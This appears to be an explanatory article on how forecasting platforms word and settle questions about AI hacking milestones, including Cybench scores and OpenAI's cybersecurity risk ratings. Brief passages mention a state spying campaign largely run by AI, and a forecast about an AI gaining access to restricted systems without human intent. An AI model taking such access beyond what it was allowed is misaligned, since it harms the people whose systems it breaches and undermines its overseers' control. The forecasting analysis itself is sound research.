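# How forecasting platforms have worded and resolved questions on AI hacking milestones

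## How forecasting platforms write and settle questions about hacking

A forecasting platform is a website where members of the public put probabilities on future events and later see how well they did. Metaculus publishes the median of its users' forecasts, with more weight on recent ones. Manifold, Polymarket and Kalshi are prediction markets, where users buy shares that pay out if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents on the dollar implies a chance of about 30%. Manifold uses play money called mana, while Polymarket and Kalshi use real money.

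Since at least 2023, people have used forecasting platforms to ask when AI systems will reach hacking milestones, such as finding a previously unknown software flaw or winning a hacking contest. The resulting percentages are easier to quote than to interpret, because each depends on how the question is worded and who judges the outcome.

### The parts of a question

A forecasting question has a title, a deadline, resolution criteria (the text that fixes what must happen, by when and on whose evidence), usually a source of evidence, and a resolver, the person or body that decides the outcome. Manifold's *Will GPT-5.3-Codex (or successor) independently fix a critical security vulnerability*, a market on an OpenAI coding model, had a deadline of July 1, 2026. Its outcome depends on how the criteria define "critical". They include any flaw that scores at least 9.0 on CVSS, the standard ten-point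 severity scale, and any flaw that lets an attacker run code remotely, gain extra privileges or extract data. Many flaws of the second kind score well below 9.0, so the market covers more flaws than a trader who read only the title would expect.

Polymarket tells traders that the title describes a question but the rules determine how it resolves. Metaculus compares a question's resolution criteria to a legal contract and, except in rare cases, ignores the background text when resolving it.

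Traders can still lose money on a correct forecast. In 2025 Kalshi ran a market on the size of the Oscars' television audience, whose criteria settled it once a major news source published the figure. According to *Mantic Monday*, Astral Codex Ten's column on prediction markets, the New York Times published a number within minutes of the ceremony, without calling it preliminary, and a higher, corrected number the next day. Kalshi ruled that the first article had settled the market, so traders who had bet on the correct figure lost their money.

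### What a question can resolve to

Most hacking questions resolve Yes or No. Others resolve to a number or a date, or to "above the range" if the true value is beyond the upper end of the scale forecasters were given.

Markets can also pay out in part. A Manifold creator who thinks the answer lies between Yes and No may resolve to a percentage, though the site advises against this without a good reason. In *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?*, a Manifold user argues for doing it more often, so that a market on an event that three-quarters happened would pay out at 75% and avoid a dispute. Kalshi, which uses real money, may settle some markets at the last fair price or at 50-50, according to its *Market FAQs*.

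The remaining outcome is N/A, which cancels the question. On Manifold, a cancellation returns everyone's mana and takes back the profits of people who had already sold, which can push their balances below zero. Metaculus divides N/A into two categories and scores neither. It resolves a question as Ambiguous when nobody can establish what happened, and as Annulled when the facts are clear but the question didn't cover them. Metaculus introduced annulment only in April 2023, so an older question labeled "Ambiguous" may have had flawed wording even though the facts were clear.

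Questions about hacking are prone to both problems, because victims hide break-ins and investigators disagree about who carried them out and with what tools. A milestone may also have passed before anyone wrote the question. Metaculus gives an example from outside hacking, a question on whether Facebook would add a feature to explain its news feed recommendations. Metaculus resolved it as Ambiguous because Facebook had already added one without the question writer knowing. Any question about an AI "first" in hacking runs the same risk, since a laboratory or an intelligence agency could already have achieved it in private. Metaculus is also wary of questions that have no clear way to resolve as No. An example would be whether an AI has ever secretly broken into some network, which a leak could show to be true but no evidence could rule out.

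### Who decides

On the main Metaculus site, only staff administrators resolve questions. Moderators review and edit proposed questions but don't decide outcomes, and Metaculus tells authors not to reserve that power for themselves. Staff usually reject a question that would take them more than about fifteen minutes to resolve, unless it is important enough to justify the effort. This encourages authors to rely on published scores and official statements rather than ask questions like "did the AI do most of the work?", which somebody would have to investigate. For the few questions it considers most important, Metaculus can appoint a Resolution Council, a named person or group that makes the final decision. Administrators may also replace a defunct source, and may re-resolve a question if they find a mistake.

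None of that control applies in Metaculus Communities, the semi-independent spaces that volunteer curators run on the same site. In *Experimenting With Metaculus Communities*, the post announcing them, christian wrote that curators could publish questions in minutes and "resolve them at will", and that scores there would not count on the main leaderboards. Several of the AI hacking questions on Metaculus sit in Communities, so Metaculus staff will not necessarily judge them.

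On Manifold, the person who created a market decides how it resolves, and may use personal judgement and also bet on the result. Under their working guide, moderators correct a resolution that everyone agrees is wrong but leave one that can be defended, "even if poorly". If the creator has gone quiet and the criteria are unclear, three moderators must agree on what the criteria mean. If they can't agree, the market resolves N/A.

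Each Kalshi contract names its data source, and Kalshi determines the outcome from the contract's terms and that source's data. Traders can ask for a settlement, but Kalshi's markets team makes the decision. According to DeFi Rate's *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)*, a committee of the company's board can rule on ambiguous or disputed cases.

Polymarket hands the matter to the public:

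1. Anyone may propose an outcome by putting up a bond, typically $750.
2. If nobody objects within two hours, the outcome stands and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward.
3. An objector must post an equal bond, which triggers a second proposal.
4. If someone disputes the second proposal too, the holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA vote, after a debate of one to two days.

A disputed market takes four to six days in total to settle. Voters on the losing side forfeit tokens to the winners, so each has a reason to vote the way they expect the others to, which usually means voting for the truth. Astral Codex Ten describes an exception from March 2025, when holders of Yes shares pushed through a vote that Ukraine had agreed to a mineral deal with the United States while few people were voting and Polymarket's staff were out of the office. It identifies no other genuine breakdown on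 the platform, which settles about a thousand markets a month. The other disputes it lists arose from ambiguous rules.

The choice of judge can change the result even when nobody disputes the facts. The law firm Steptoe describes how two exchanges settled whether the rapper Cardi B would "perform" at the 2026 Super Bowl. She danced in the background of the halftime show without a microphone. Polymarket paid out on Yes. Kalshi, whose rulebook excluded dancing without singing or playing an instrument, found the case unclear and split the payout at the last traded price, 74 cents for No and 26 cents for Yes. Much of the trouble with AI hacking questions similarly comes from unclear words, such as "autonomously" or "comparable".

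### The hacking terms

A zero-day is a software flaw that is unknown to those who could fix it or has no fix yet. Not every new bug is a zero-day. NYU Tandon's *AI agents are getting better at writing code* reports a test in which AI systems searched 188 open-source codebases and found 17 new bugs, 15 of them zero-days.

A CVE is a numbered entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. The number shows that a flaw is on record but gives little indication of how dangerous it is. At a forum the CVE Program (2026) held in July on AI-driven discovery, participants said that more vulnerabilities do not automatically mean more risk.

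Capture the flag, or CTF, is a hacking contest in which teams break into prepared systems to find hidden strings called flags. The computer scientist Kang calls such events essentially training exercises and questions how well the results carry over to real systems. Cybench, a benchmark that appears in several forecasting questions, has 40 tasks from four professional-level CTF contests.

A bug bounty is a payment an organisation makes to outsiders who report flaws in its systems. HackerOne, a large bug bounty platform, ranks the people who report flaws.

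### Who has asked

Metaculus asked about hacking before it asked about AI hacking. *Will a new zero day vulnerability be exploited* (Metaculus) asked whether a zero-day would expose the personal data of 100 million Americans by mid-2022, and it resolved No. The site's first AI questions were also about catastrophes. *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023) asked whether people would widely attribute such a disaster to an AI cyberattack before 2025, and it also resolved No. A companion question by the same users, *Will a theft of >$10M of intellectual property be widely attributed*, applied the same test to theft. *Will a large-scale cyberattack in which Generative AI plays an important causal role occur* (Metaculus, 2025), in the Metaculus Community for the AI critic Gary Marcus, set a lower threshold, asking about a large-scale attack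 instead of a billion-dollar disaster.

Questions about what AI systems can do, rather than the damage they cause, are more common on Manifold. *Will an AI agent autonomously discover and report a novel security vulnerability* depends on whether a CVE credits AI. In *Stephen Casper*, a market named after an AI safety researcher, traders bet on whether a system with hacking skills comparable to those of Anthropic's Claude Mythos will be widely available by the end of 2026. The longest-dated question, also on Manifold, runs to 2045 and concerns an AI that gains access to restricted, high-risk systems without any human intending a major breach.

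The forecast of hacking ability with the most participants came from outside these platforms. AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, ran a survey at the start of 2025 with questions on Cybench and on OpenAI's own rating of its models' cybersecurity risk. The leaderboard ranked 413 people, according to *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. The best Cybench score rose faster than the participants' combined forecast. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project made the resolution decisions, so he kept his own entry anonymous. Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* copied the questions into a Community moderated by a volunteer. Manifold's copy, *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?*, named AI Digest as its source, so it did not add an independent judgement of what counted as a score. AI Digest and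 the AI Futures Project ran a new edition of the survey for 2026.

The Forecasting Research Institute, one of two research organisations that have asked about the harm hacking causes, surveys a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert expected the cybercrime losses that victims report to the FBI to rise from nearly $21 billion in 2025 to $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow, and to $70 billion if it is rapid. An official total makes such a question easy to settle, but it doesn't show how much of the loss is due to AI. The survey also asked when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds. Days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two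 Anthropic models, but the order did not count because both models had already been released.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative, a crowd-forecasting project that has since ended, asked *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025). To qualify, an attack had to use AI substantially, be attributed to a state, and measurably disrupt critical infrastructure in a G20 country before July 2026. Espionage alone did not count, which would probably have ruled out the best-known case at the time, a Chinese state-sponsored spying campaign in which, by Anthropic's account, AI did 80 to 90% of the work. The question resolved No.

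The Polymarket markets closest to this subject are about access to powerful models, not what the models can break into. Polymarket Explorer's *Claude Mythos released by…?* is a third-party copy of one such market, whose rules exclude a closed beta and make Anthropic's announcements the main source. Orrery, a site that tracks Polymarket, showed an open dispute over whether Anthropic had given the US government access to Mythos, with the price already at 99 cents.

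The number of people behind each forecast, shown in the table, varied widely. A date in brackets marks a question that was still open when someone copied the page. For OpenAI's rating, the count comes from the resolved question, Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI*, but the forecast comes from an earlier copy of the page, when only three people had taken part.

| Question | Where | People | Forecast |
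|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion disaster from an AI cyberattack before 2025 | dschwarz and will_aldred, Metaculus | 84 | 1% |
| Zero-day exposes 100 million Americans' data by mid-2022 | Metaculus | 68 | 1% |
| State-backed AI attack disrupts infrastructure before July 2026 | RAND Forecasting Initiative | 67 | 4% |
| $10 million theft by an AI cyberattack before 2025 | dschwarz and will_aldred, Metaculus | 63 | 5% (October 2024) |
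| AI agent credited in a CVE by end of 2026 | Manifold | 17 | 90% (April 2026) |
| OpenAI rates a model Medium or higher on cybersecurity by end of 2025 | Metaculus Community | 8 | 60% (November 2025) |
| Codex model fixes a critical flaw in its own code by July 2026 | Manifold | 5 | 10% (February 2026) |
| AI gains access to restricted systems by 2045 | Manifold | 5 | 60% (February 2026) |
| Best Cybench score by end of 2025 | Metaculus Community | 3 | 62.3% (November 2025) |
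| Large attack with a generative AI cause by end of 2025 | Metaculus Community | 3 | 19% (September 2025) |

Questions about disasters drew the most forecasters, nearly all of whom thought the disasters unlikely, while questions about what AI can do drew only a handful. The venue probably matters as much as the topic, since the Gary Marcus question also concerned a major attack but drew only three forecasters in a Community whose scores do not count on the main site. The median of three forecasts is roughly the middle person's forecast. Similarly, one modest bet can move the price a long way in a thinly traded market. A figure like 62.3% for Cybench therefore deserves far less weight as the view of a crowd than the 1% from 84 forecasters, even though it looks as precise.

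## The best Cybench score by the end of 2025

AI Digest and Metaculus asked for the best Cybench score by the end of 2025 as a percentage, while Manifold asked traders to choose between percentage ranges. The difference matters because Anthropic, whose model set the top score, did not run all of Cybench's tasks.

### The benchmark

An AI system's Cybench score is the share of the 40 capture-the-flag tasks that it solves. The tasks vary widely in difficulty. According to Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, the first professional team to solve one task took 5 minutes, while the first to solve another took 24 hours and 54 minutes. They put human performance at 100% because at least one professional team solved each task. No single team had to solve all 40, so a typical professional would probably score much lower.

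Cybench's tasks are public and come from past contests, so their solutions may have been in a model's training data. Live contests avoid this problem by setting new tasks. AI Digest limited the question to the 40 tasks in the original August 2024 paper, in case the benchmark's maintainers later replaced some of them.

### Which attempts counted

Manifold's market page gives AI Digest's conditions for a score to count:

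- The AI system has no systematic advantage over the human contestants, such as internet access that they lacked.
- It makes at most ten attempts at each task.
- It uses no more compute than the wages of a human doing the same task would buy.
- If there is evidence that training on the tasks substantially raised a score, the resolver adjusts or disqualifies it.

Under pass@10, a task counts as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds. If a model has probability p of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving the task at least once in ten attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^10. A task that the model solves 10% of the time therefore has a 65% chance of counting as solved under pass@10, and a 96% chance under pass@30. The expected overall score is the average of these chances across all the tasks. Extra attempts don't help with tasks that the model never solves,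 so the gain depends on how many tasks it solves only some of the time.

AI Digest allowed up to ten attempts because professional teams can usually submit more than one flag. Contests often impose waiting periods, and some deduct points for wrong answers. Because these policies vary, AI Digest described its limit as a judgement call.

Binksmith and colleagues were stricter about SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real programming problems, where they accepted only a single attempt. They did not count the 71.7% that OpenAI had reported for its o3 model because it was the best of five attempts. Picking the best of five fixes requires running the hidden tests that define a correct one, and a human programmer at work generally doesn't have those tests. A hacking contestant, however, does learn whether a flag is right, because the contest checks it.

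Binksmith and colleagues were much more lenient with RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks. They accepted a result from a Claude model that had made 128 attempts at each task, because the whole run cost less than paying human experts.

The comparison with human contestants is reasonable but imprecise, because a team that submits a wrong flag keeps what it has learned, while a model usually starts each of its ten attempts from scratch.

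The compute limit is harder to check, because Anthropic gives no cost per task for its Cybench results. The limit probably made little difference. Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) reports a cost of about $45 for thirty attempts at a task on CyberGym, a benchmark in which models reproduce known flaws in real software. Ten attempts would cost about $15, less than most security professionals charge for an hour. The limit would be tightest on the easiest tasks, since a two-minute task would allow only about $3 of compute if a professional costs $100 an hour.

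### The forecast and the result

While the survey was open, from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025, AI Digest told respondents that the best score so far was 35%, by a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1, but Binksmith and colleagues didn't know that at the time.

The median forecast was 62%, and AI Digest resolved the question at 82%. These figures come from a review that Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, wrote with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. The 20-point gap was larger than on any of the survey's other percentage-scored benchmarks. Respondents came within a point of the result on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and overestimated SWE-bench Verified by about 7 points.

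Yet half of the 421 respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, so the group was hardly sceptical about AI.

Respondents were also too confident about Cybench. Some of the 345 people who answered the question added a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result, but only 70% of the 130 valid ranges contained it. The proportion was between 85% and 87% for RE-Bench, SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld, a test of everyday computer use.

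Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations that respondents had left and suggested two causes:

- Some respondents argued that the tasks were hard, without working out where the existing trend in scores would lead.
- Many expected AI companies to keep high scores quiet, because a high score would suggest that a model could carry out real attacks and invite scrutiny.

The question required only one company to publish a high Cybench score, and Anthropic kept publishing its scores. Forecasters still had reason to consider that companies might withhold results, since an unpublished score could not have counted. OpenAI had reported o3's results on its own private set of hacking tasks, and as of May 2025 nobody had published an o3 score on Cybench.

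The outdated starting score probably made the error larger. The median respondent expected a rise of 27 percentage points from 35%. The same rise from 45% would have given 72% and halved the error. Epoch AI considers an old baseline when it explains why respondents underestimated AI companies' revenue, but it doesn't do so for Cybench.

AI Futures Project singles out Cybench as a question on which three of its staff, Jonas Vollmer, Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo, did particularly well compared with everyone else. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who finished third overall, writes in Planned Obsolescence that she overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath.

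Three months after the survey closed, Romeo Dean, who helped write it, published *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI Futures Project's AI 2027 scenario. He estimated that the leading US company's best model scored 40% on Cybench in December 2024, and predicted 80% by December 2025 and 100% by December 2026. For the leading Chinese company, he predicted 50% and 90% by the same dates. He extended past scores along a logistic curve, which rises steeply in the middle and flattens near 100%.

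Dean's conditions, up to ten attempts at no more than human cost, were close to the survey's. But he was forecasting the best model inside a company, which he expected to be ahead of any public model. Anthropic's published score of 82%, from single attempts, was already higher than his forecast for unreleased models with ten attempts. His forecast was therefore probably too low, though much closer than the survey's.

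The Metaculus estimate was 62.3% when the question had three forecasters. A later copy of the question shows nine forecasters and an estimate of 82.6%, which is so close to the result that some of the nine had probably seen it.

### 32 tasks out of 39, or out of 40

The 82% is the score of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. In the model's system card, the document of test results published with a release, Anthropic reports a Cybench score of 0.82 on 39 of the 40 tasks. Anthropic couldn't run the remaining task because of infrastructure and timing problems. Cotra gives the count as 32 out of 39.

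The question asked for the percentage of the original 40 tasks solved. Claude's score covered only 39 tasks, and the 32 it solved are 82% of 39 but 80% of 40. AI Digest used 82%, which in effect assumes that Claude would have done as well on the missing task as on the others. It treated RE-Bench similarly, using a score that covered only five of the seven tasks.

Either figure is defensible. Anthropic left the task out for a reason other than Claude failing it, so counting it as a failure would probably understate the model's ability slightly. But a company that chooses which tasks to run can raise its score by leaving out hard ones, even unintentionally.

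Later results suggest that the choice of tasks affects the score. Anthropic cut its selection to 35 tasks, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.89 on them, according to the *Cybench* page in a set of online notes on the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model. Its earlier average of 0.82 over 39 tasks is equivalent to about 32 solved tasks, and 0.89 over 35 is equivalent to about 31. If the 35 tasks were all among the earlier 39, Opus 4.5 had solved only about one of the four that Anthropic dropped. Those four may have been hard or faulty. Anthropic may also have changed its test setup between the two runs, which would make the comparison less reliable.

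The 0.82 is also an "average pass@1", Anthropic's term for the model's average success rate on a single attempt. A model with that average might solve some tasks every time and others half the time. Because the score is rounded, 0.82 of 39 tasks could be anything from 31.8 to 32.2 tasks, or 79.5% to 80.4% of 40. The published score therefore could not have settled a question on whether a model would reach 80% of the original 40 tasks in 2025.

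The survey allowed ten attempts, but this did not affect the result because Anthropic published no ten-attempt Cybench score for Opus 4.5. Anthropic had reported that Sonnet 4.5 scored 60% with one attempt and 76.5% with ten, on slightly different sets of tasks. A much smaller gain would have taken Opus 4.5 above 85%. The best score under AI Digest's rules was therefore probably higher than 82%, but no one had published it.

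Sonnet 4.5 has at least four scores on the same benchmark, depending on the source and the number of attempts:

| Source | Attempts per task | Tasks run | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TakeOverBench | not stated | not stated | 55% |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.5 system card | 1 | 39 | 60% |
| Anthropic, October 2025 post | 10 | 37 | 76.5% |
| Anthropic, Sonnet 4.5 system card | 30 | 37 | over 80% |

The lowest figure comes from TakeOverBench's *Cyber-offense*, a page that tracks AI hacking ability. In 2026 it still showed a Cybench score of 55%, with a note that there had been no update for six months, although Anthropic had published a score of 82% long before. A question that named this page as its source would have resolved far below 82%.

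### Scores that fall between two answers

Manifold's market offered six answers, each written as a percentage and as a number of tasks: 47.5% or less (0 to 19 tasks), 50% to 60% (20 to 24), 62.5% to 72.5% (25 to 29), 75% to 85% (30 to 34), 87.5% to 97.5% (35 to 39), and 100% (40). The gaps between the ranges are each 2.5 percentage points, or one task in 40, so every possible result fits one answer if a company runs all 40 tasks and reports how many its model solved.

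If a developer runs only some of Cybench's tasks, its score can match none of the question's answer options, or two of them. The table shows the actual results for Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, along with two hypothetical scores that Anthropic could have reported from its 37 tasks.

| Result | Percentage of tasks run | Percentage of 40 | Answer by percentage of tasks run | Answer by number solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
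| Opus 4.5, 32 of 39 | 82.1% | 80% | 75% to 85% | 75% to 85% |
| Sonnet 4.5, about 28 of 37 (ten attempts) | 76.5% | 71% | 75% to 85% | 62.5% to 72.5% |
| 32 of 37 | 86.5% | 80% | none | 75% to 85% |
| 33 of 37 | 89.2% | 82.5% | 87.5% to 97.5% | 75% to 85% |

The Sonnet 4.5 row was a problem for traders in October 2025, when that model had the best ten-attempt score. One trader commented on Manifold that the model seemed to have solved 30 tasks and that Anthropic had skipped three others because of infrastructure limits, so the true total was clearly at least 30.

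The figure of 30 probably came from a test with thirty attempts, three times as many as the rules allowed. Thirty out of 37 is 81%, and Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports a score above 80% only with thirty attempts. With ten attempts, the model solved 76.5% of the tasks, or about 28. The trader's conclusion is still reasonable if Sonnet 4.5 would have done as well on the three missing tasks as on the rest, since 76.5% of 40 is 30.6.

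Even when a company runs all 40 tasks, its average score over repeated runs can also fall into the gaps between answers. An average of 86%, for example, fits none of the six answers, and neither does the survey's own median forecast of 62%.

In Manifold's sister market on RE-Bench, *What will be the best normalized score achieved on the original 7*, adjacent ranges share a boundary, and a score exactly on that boundary goes to the higher range. Manifold's Cybench market had no such rule and didn't say how to handle missing tasks. It named AI Digest as its source, so a resolver could simply use AI Digest's percentage, but if that had been 86.5%, the resolver would have had to choose an answer without guidance.

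The gaps between the ranges did not affect the outcome, because AI Digest's 82% and Cotra's count of 32 solved tasks out of 39 both fall within 75% to 85%. Two more solved tasks would have put the score in a gap, since 34 out of 39 is 87.2%, just short of the next range.

### A payout before the result

Manifold also ran a version of the market with real prizes. Traders used a currency called Sweepcash, which they could turn into money. Manifold shut the product down in early 2025, and kept open only those markets that were due to close before March 3. The Cybench market had more than ten months to run, so on February 13 Manifold paid out a part of the prize on every answer:

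| Answer | Payout |
|---|---|
| 100% | 19% |
| 87.5% to 97.5% | 23% |
| 75% to 85% | 20% |
| 62.5% to 72.5% | 17% |
| 50% to 60% | 9% |
| 47.5% or less | 12% |

The payouts add up to 100% and were presumably the market's prices at the time. If so, each trader received roughly what their shares would have sold for that day. Cancelling the market as N/A would have returned the original stakes instead.

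Traders who bet on the range that eventually proved correct received only 20 cents on the dollar, less than the 23 cents paid for the range above it. Bets on 47.5% or less paid 12 cents, although the actual result was far higher.

The prices are weak evidence of what a crowd believed. Traders with no information would price each of the six answers at about 17%, and only one price was more than 6 points away from that. Traders did favour high scores, with 62% of the payout going to answers of 75% or above, so they were somewhat more optimistic than the survey's median respondent. The play-money market continued as normal, which is why the trader comments about Sonnet 4.5 are much later than the payout.

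### What counts as "Claude Opus 4 scale"

Risk Threshold Forecasting, a Metaculus community, asks for a date instead of a score. In *When will 80% accuracy be achieved on Cybench by a Claude Opus*, forecasters predict when a "Claude Opus 4 scale model by Anthropic" will reach 80%. The Sonnet version uses Claude Sonnet 4 as the reference for scale, and the OpenAI version, which had a single forecaster, uses GPT-4.1.

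The questions probably date from around the middle of 2025. Metaculus' *When will Anthropic first report that an AI system reached or surpassed* (2025), a question in the same Community on biological and other weapons risks, opened on June 25 that year, when Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 were all recent models. Presumably the aim was to find out how soon models of a given size would become good at hacking, since smaller models are cheaper to run and more people can use them.

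The titles don't define "scale", however, and the answer depends on what it means. If it means model size or training compute, outsiders can't check, because Anthropic doesn't publish either for its Claude models. If it means the product line, Opus 4.5 counts because of its name, and the date would be November 2025.

"Scale" could also refer to ability, in which case Sonnet 4.5 could count as an Opus 4 scale model. Anthropic described it as comparable or superior to Opus 4.1 in many aspects of cybersecurity, as well as cheaper and faster. A forecaster could even argue that the phrase covers Opus 4 itself. A trader on the Manifold market put Opus 4's score at 22 out of 39, or 56%, but better tools or more attempts might raise it.

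The word "accuracy" adds to the uncertainty because the titles don't limit the number of attempts. Suppose everyone agrees that Sonnet 4.5 is a Sonnet 4 scale model. Its September 2025 system card shows that it passed 80% with thirty attempts, fell short with ten, and scored 60% with one. The next Sonnet model in the online notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 96% on single attempts in 2026. The date therefore moves by several months depending on how many attempts are allowed.

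Likewise, Opus 4.5's 82% on 39 tasks clears the threshold, but as a share of all 40 tasks it could be just under or just over 80%.

GPT-4.1 is harder still because OpenAI does not publish the size of its models, so outsiders can't tell which later ones are on the same scale. OpenAI also reported o3's results on its own set of hacking tasks, so a forecaster would have to hope that someone else tests the right model on Cybench.

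The same Community reused the phrase for a different test in Metaculus' *When will an 8 hour, 80% reliability time horizon be achieved*, which asks when a Claude Opus 4 scale model will have an 80% success rate on tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, as measured by the research organisation METR. A resolver's definition of "scale" for the Cybench question will presumably have to apply there too.

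### After models reached 100%

Anthropic's newest models, Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) and Claude Mythos Preview, have since scored 1.00, the maximum, on single attempts at Cybench tasks, according to the online notes. *Section 3*, another page of the same notes, describes the benchmark as saturated, meaning that it can no longer distinguish between the strongest models.

Dean had expected a score of 100% in December 2026, so by Anthropic's figures it came about ten months early. But Anthropic tested only 35 tasks, and a strict resolver would count the other five as unsolved and give 35 out of 40, or 87.5%. If Manifold reused its six answers for a 2026 market, this result would fit "100% (40 tasks)" by percentage and "87.5% to 97.5% (35-39 tasks)" by count. The resolution would then depend on how the resolver counted the missing tasks, since the models' ability would no longer be in doubt.

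Saturation also affects the Claude Opus 4 scale question. Anthropic's largest models have now passed 80% by any reading of "accuracy", so forecasters now only have to predict how a resolver will interpret "scale" and which past model will therefore count as the first to pass. The version about GPT-4.1 may still be worth forecasting, since a benchmark can still be hard for smaller models after the strongest ones have saturated it.

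A perfect Cybench score would also overstate a model's ability to do real hacking. Dean argues that contest tasks are easier because organisers specify them clearly and choose ones that contestants can solve. He estimates that a model that solved every Cybench task, including those that took the fastest team 25 hours, would succeed on only half of the real hacking tasks that take a team of five experts five hours.

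To forecast beyond that point, Dean had to stop using Cybench and assume that hacking ability would grow along with the speed at which AI accelerates AI research, a much weaker guide than a measured score. Cotra's numerical forecasts for 2026 don't include Cybench either. For AI capabilities, she forecast METR's time horizon and an Epoch AI index that combines dozens of benchmarks, neither of which measures hacking specifically.

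## OpenAI's own cybersecurity risk rating

Besides benchmark scores, AI Digest's survey asked about OpenAI's ratings of its own models. Respondents estimated the chance that OpenAI would report, by December 31, 2025, a model with a pre-mitigation score of Medium or higher on cybersecurity. To resolve this question, AI Digest only had to read what OpenAI published, whereas for Cybench it had to decide which tasks or attempts counted. OpenAI published a Medium rating in February 2025 and abolished the Medium level seven weeks later.

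### How OpenAI rated its models

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set out how the company would rate its models' dangerous capabilities. A model could rate Low, Medium, High or Critical in each of four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy (the ability to act and acquire resources on its own), and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats.

On cybersecurity, a Low model helped attackers only with work other than programming, such as translation. A Medium model made them much faster at key tasks, such as turning a known flaw into a working attack, and the framework suggested twice the speed as the cut-off. A High model could develop valuable attacks on well-defended systems without human help, or carry out a whole operation from a detailed plan. A Critical model could develop attacks using zero-days in any software without human help, or devise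 and execute new kinds of attack when given only a goal.

Finding flaws was not enough to raise a model above the Low level, because OpenAI thought the harm came from exploiting them. A model that found hundreds of bugs but couldn't use them in an attack might still have rated Low.

"Pre-mitigation" scores come from a version of the model without safeguards, tuned to bring out the worst it could do. OpenAI ran the same tests on a version with safeguards, and the scores can differ widely. For example, OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) covers an agent that searches the web and writes reports. Without safeguards, the agent scored above 20% on every part of a test about creating biological threats. The released version refused to help and scored 0% on the physical steps. AI Digest asked for the pre-mitigation score, so its question was about what a model could do, whether or not customers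 could get it to do it.

The release rules used the post-mitigation score. OpenAI could release a model that rated Medium or below with its safeguards in place, so a move from Low to Medium did not stop a launch.

OpenAI assigns the ratings itself. A team of its staff runs the tests, and a Safety Advisory Group, whose members the company's leadership appoints, reviews the results. The leadership makes the final decision, which the board can reverse. OpenAI described its thresholds for Medium and above as speculative.

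### The Deep Research rating

The median respondent put the chance of a Medium rating at 60%, according to Epoch AI. The rating came on February 25, 2025, five weeks after the survey closed, in the Deep Research card. OpenAI rated the model Medium in all four categories and noted that no model had rated Medium on cybersecurity before. The evidence was a set of more than 100 capture-the-flag challenges, which OpenAI's in-house expert had sorted by difficulty. The model made 16 attempts at each, and OpenAI reported a pass@12 score. It also reported pass@1 scores to show how much web access had distorted the results:

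| Difficulty | No browsing, pass@12 | Browsing, pass@12 | Browsing, pass@1 | Browsing, pass@1, without contaminated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school | 82% | 92% | 62.9% | 59.1% |
| Collegiate | 55% | 91% | 56.8% | 39% |
| Professional | 47% | 70% | 29.6% | 17.7% |

The challenges were public, and in many attempts the model found key steps or whole flags in published solutions. Once OpenAI removed those attempts, browsing made no significant difference.

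This doesn't undermine the Yes resolution, because the model also passed OpenAI's Medium threshold without browsing. It does weaken a comparison by Binksmith and colleagues, who called Deep Research the leading system on the professional challenges, with 70% solved against 58% for o3. Without browsing, Deep Research solved 47%.

The step from these scores to a rating is harder to check. The definition of Medium was based on how much time a model saves human attackers, but the tests measured how many contest challenges the model solved by itself. OpenAI connected the two with "indicator" thresholds, but the card's cybersecurity section doesn't give their values. The section also warns that contests differ from real operations, because contestants get a hint and know that a flaw exists.

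The question's wording also differed slightly from the card's. The question required a pre-mitigation score, but the card gave a single cybersecurity score of Medium and described its Medium ratings elsewhere as post-mitigation. Safeguards are meant to lower a model's risk, so a model rated Medium with them should rate at least Medium without them. Yes was therefore the right answer, but a post-mitigation rating of Low would not have settled the question.

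### The April 2025 revision

On April 15, 2025, OpenAI replaced the framework. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version, kept only High and Critical, on the grounds that Low and Medium had played no operational part in its work. It also reorganised the categories:

- Cybersecurity remained, with new definitions of High and Critical.
- CBRN became "biological and chemical", while nuclear and radiological risks moved to a list of topics for further research.
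- Model autonomy split into three, of which only AI self-improvement kept risk levels.
- Persuasion left the framework altogether.

Even the scorecard got a new name, the Capabilities Report, according to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025).

The survey had asked one question about each of the four original categories. Epoch AI gives these results:

| Category | Rating when the survey opened | Rating needed for Yes | Median forecast | Outcome |
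|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low | Medium | 60% | Yes |
| Model autonomy | Low | Medium | 65% | Yes |
| CBRN | Medium | High | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium | High | 40% | N/A |

The autonomy question escaped the revision in the same way as the cybersecurity one, because OpenAI had already rated o3-mini Medium on autonomy.

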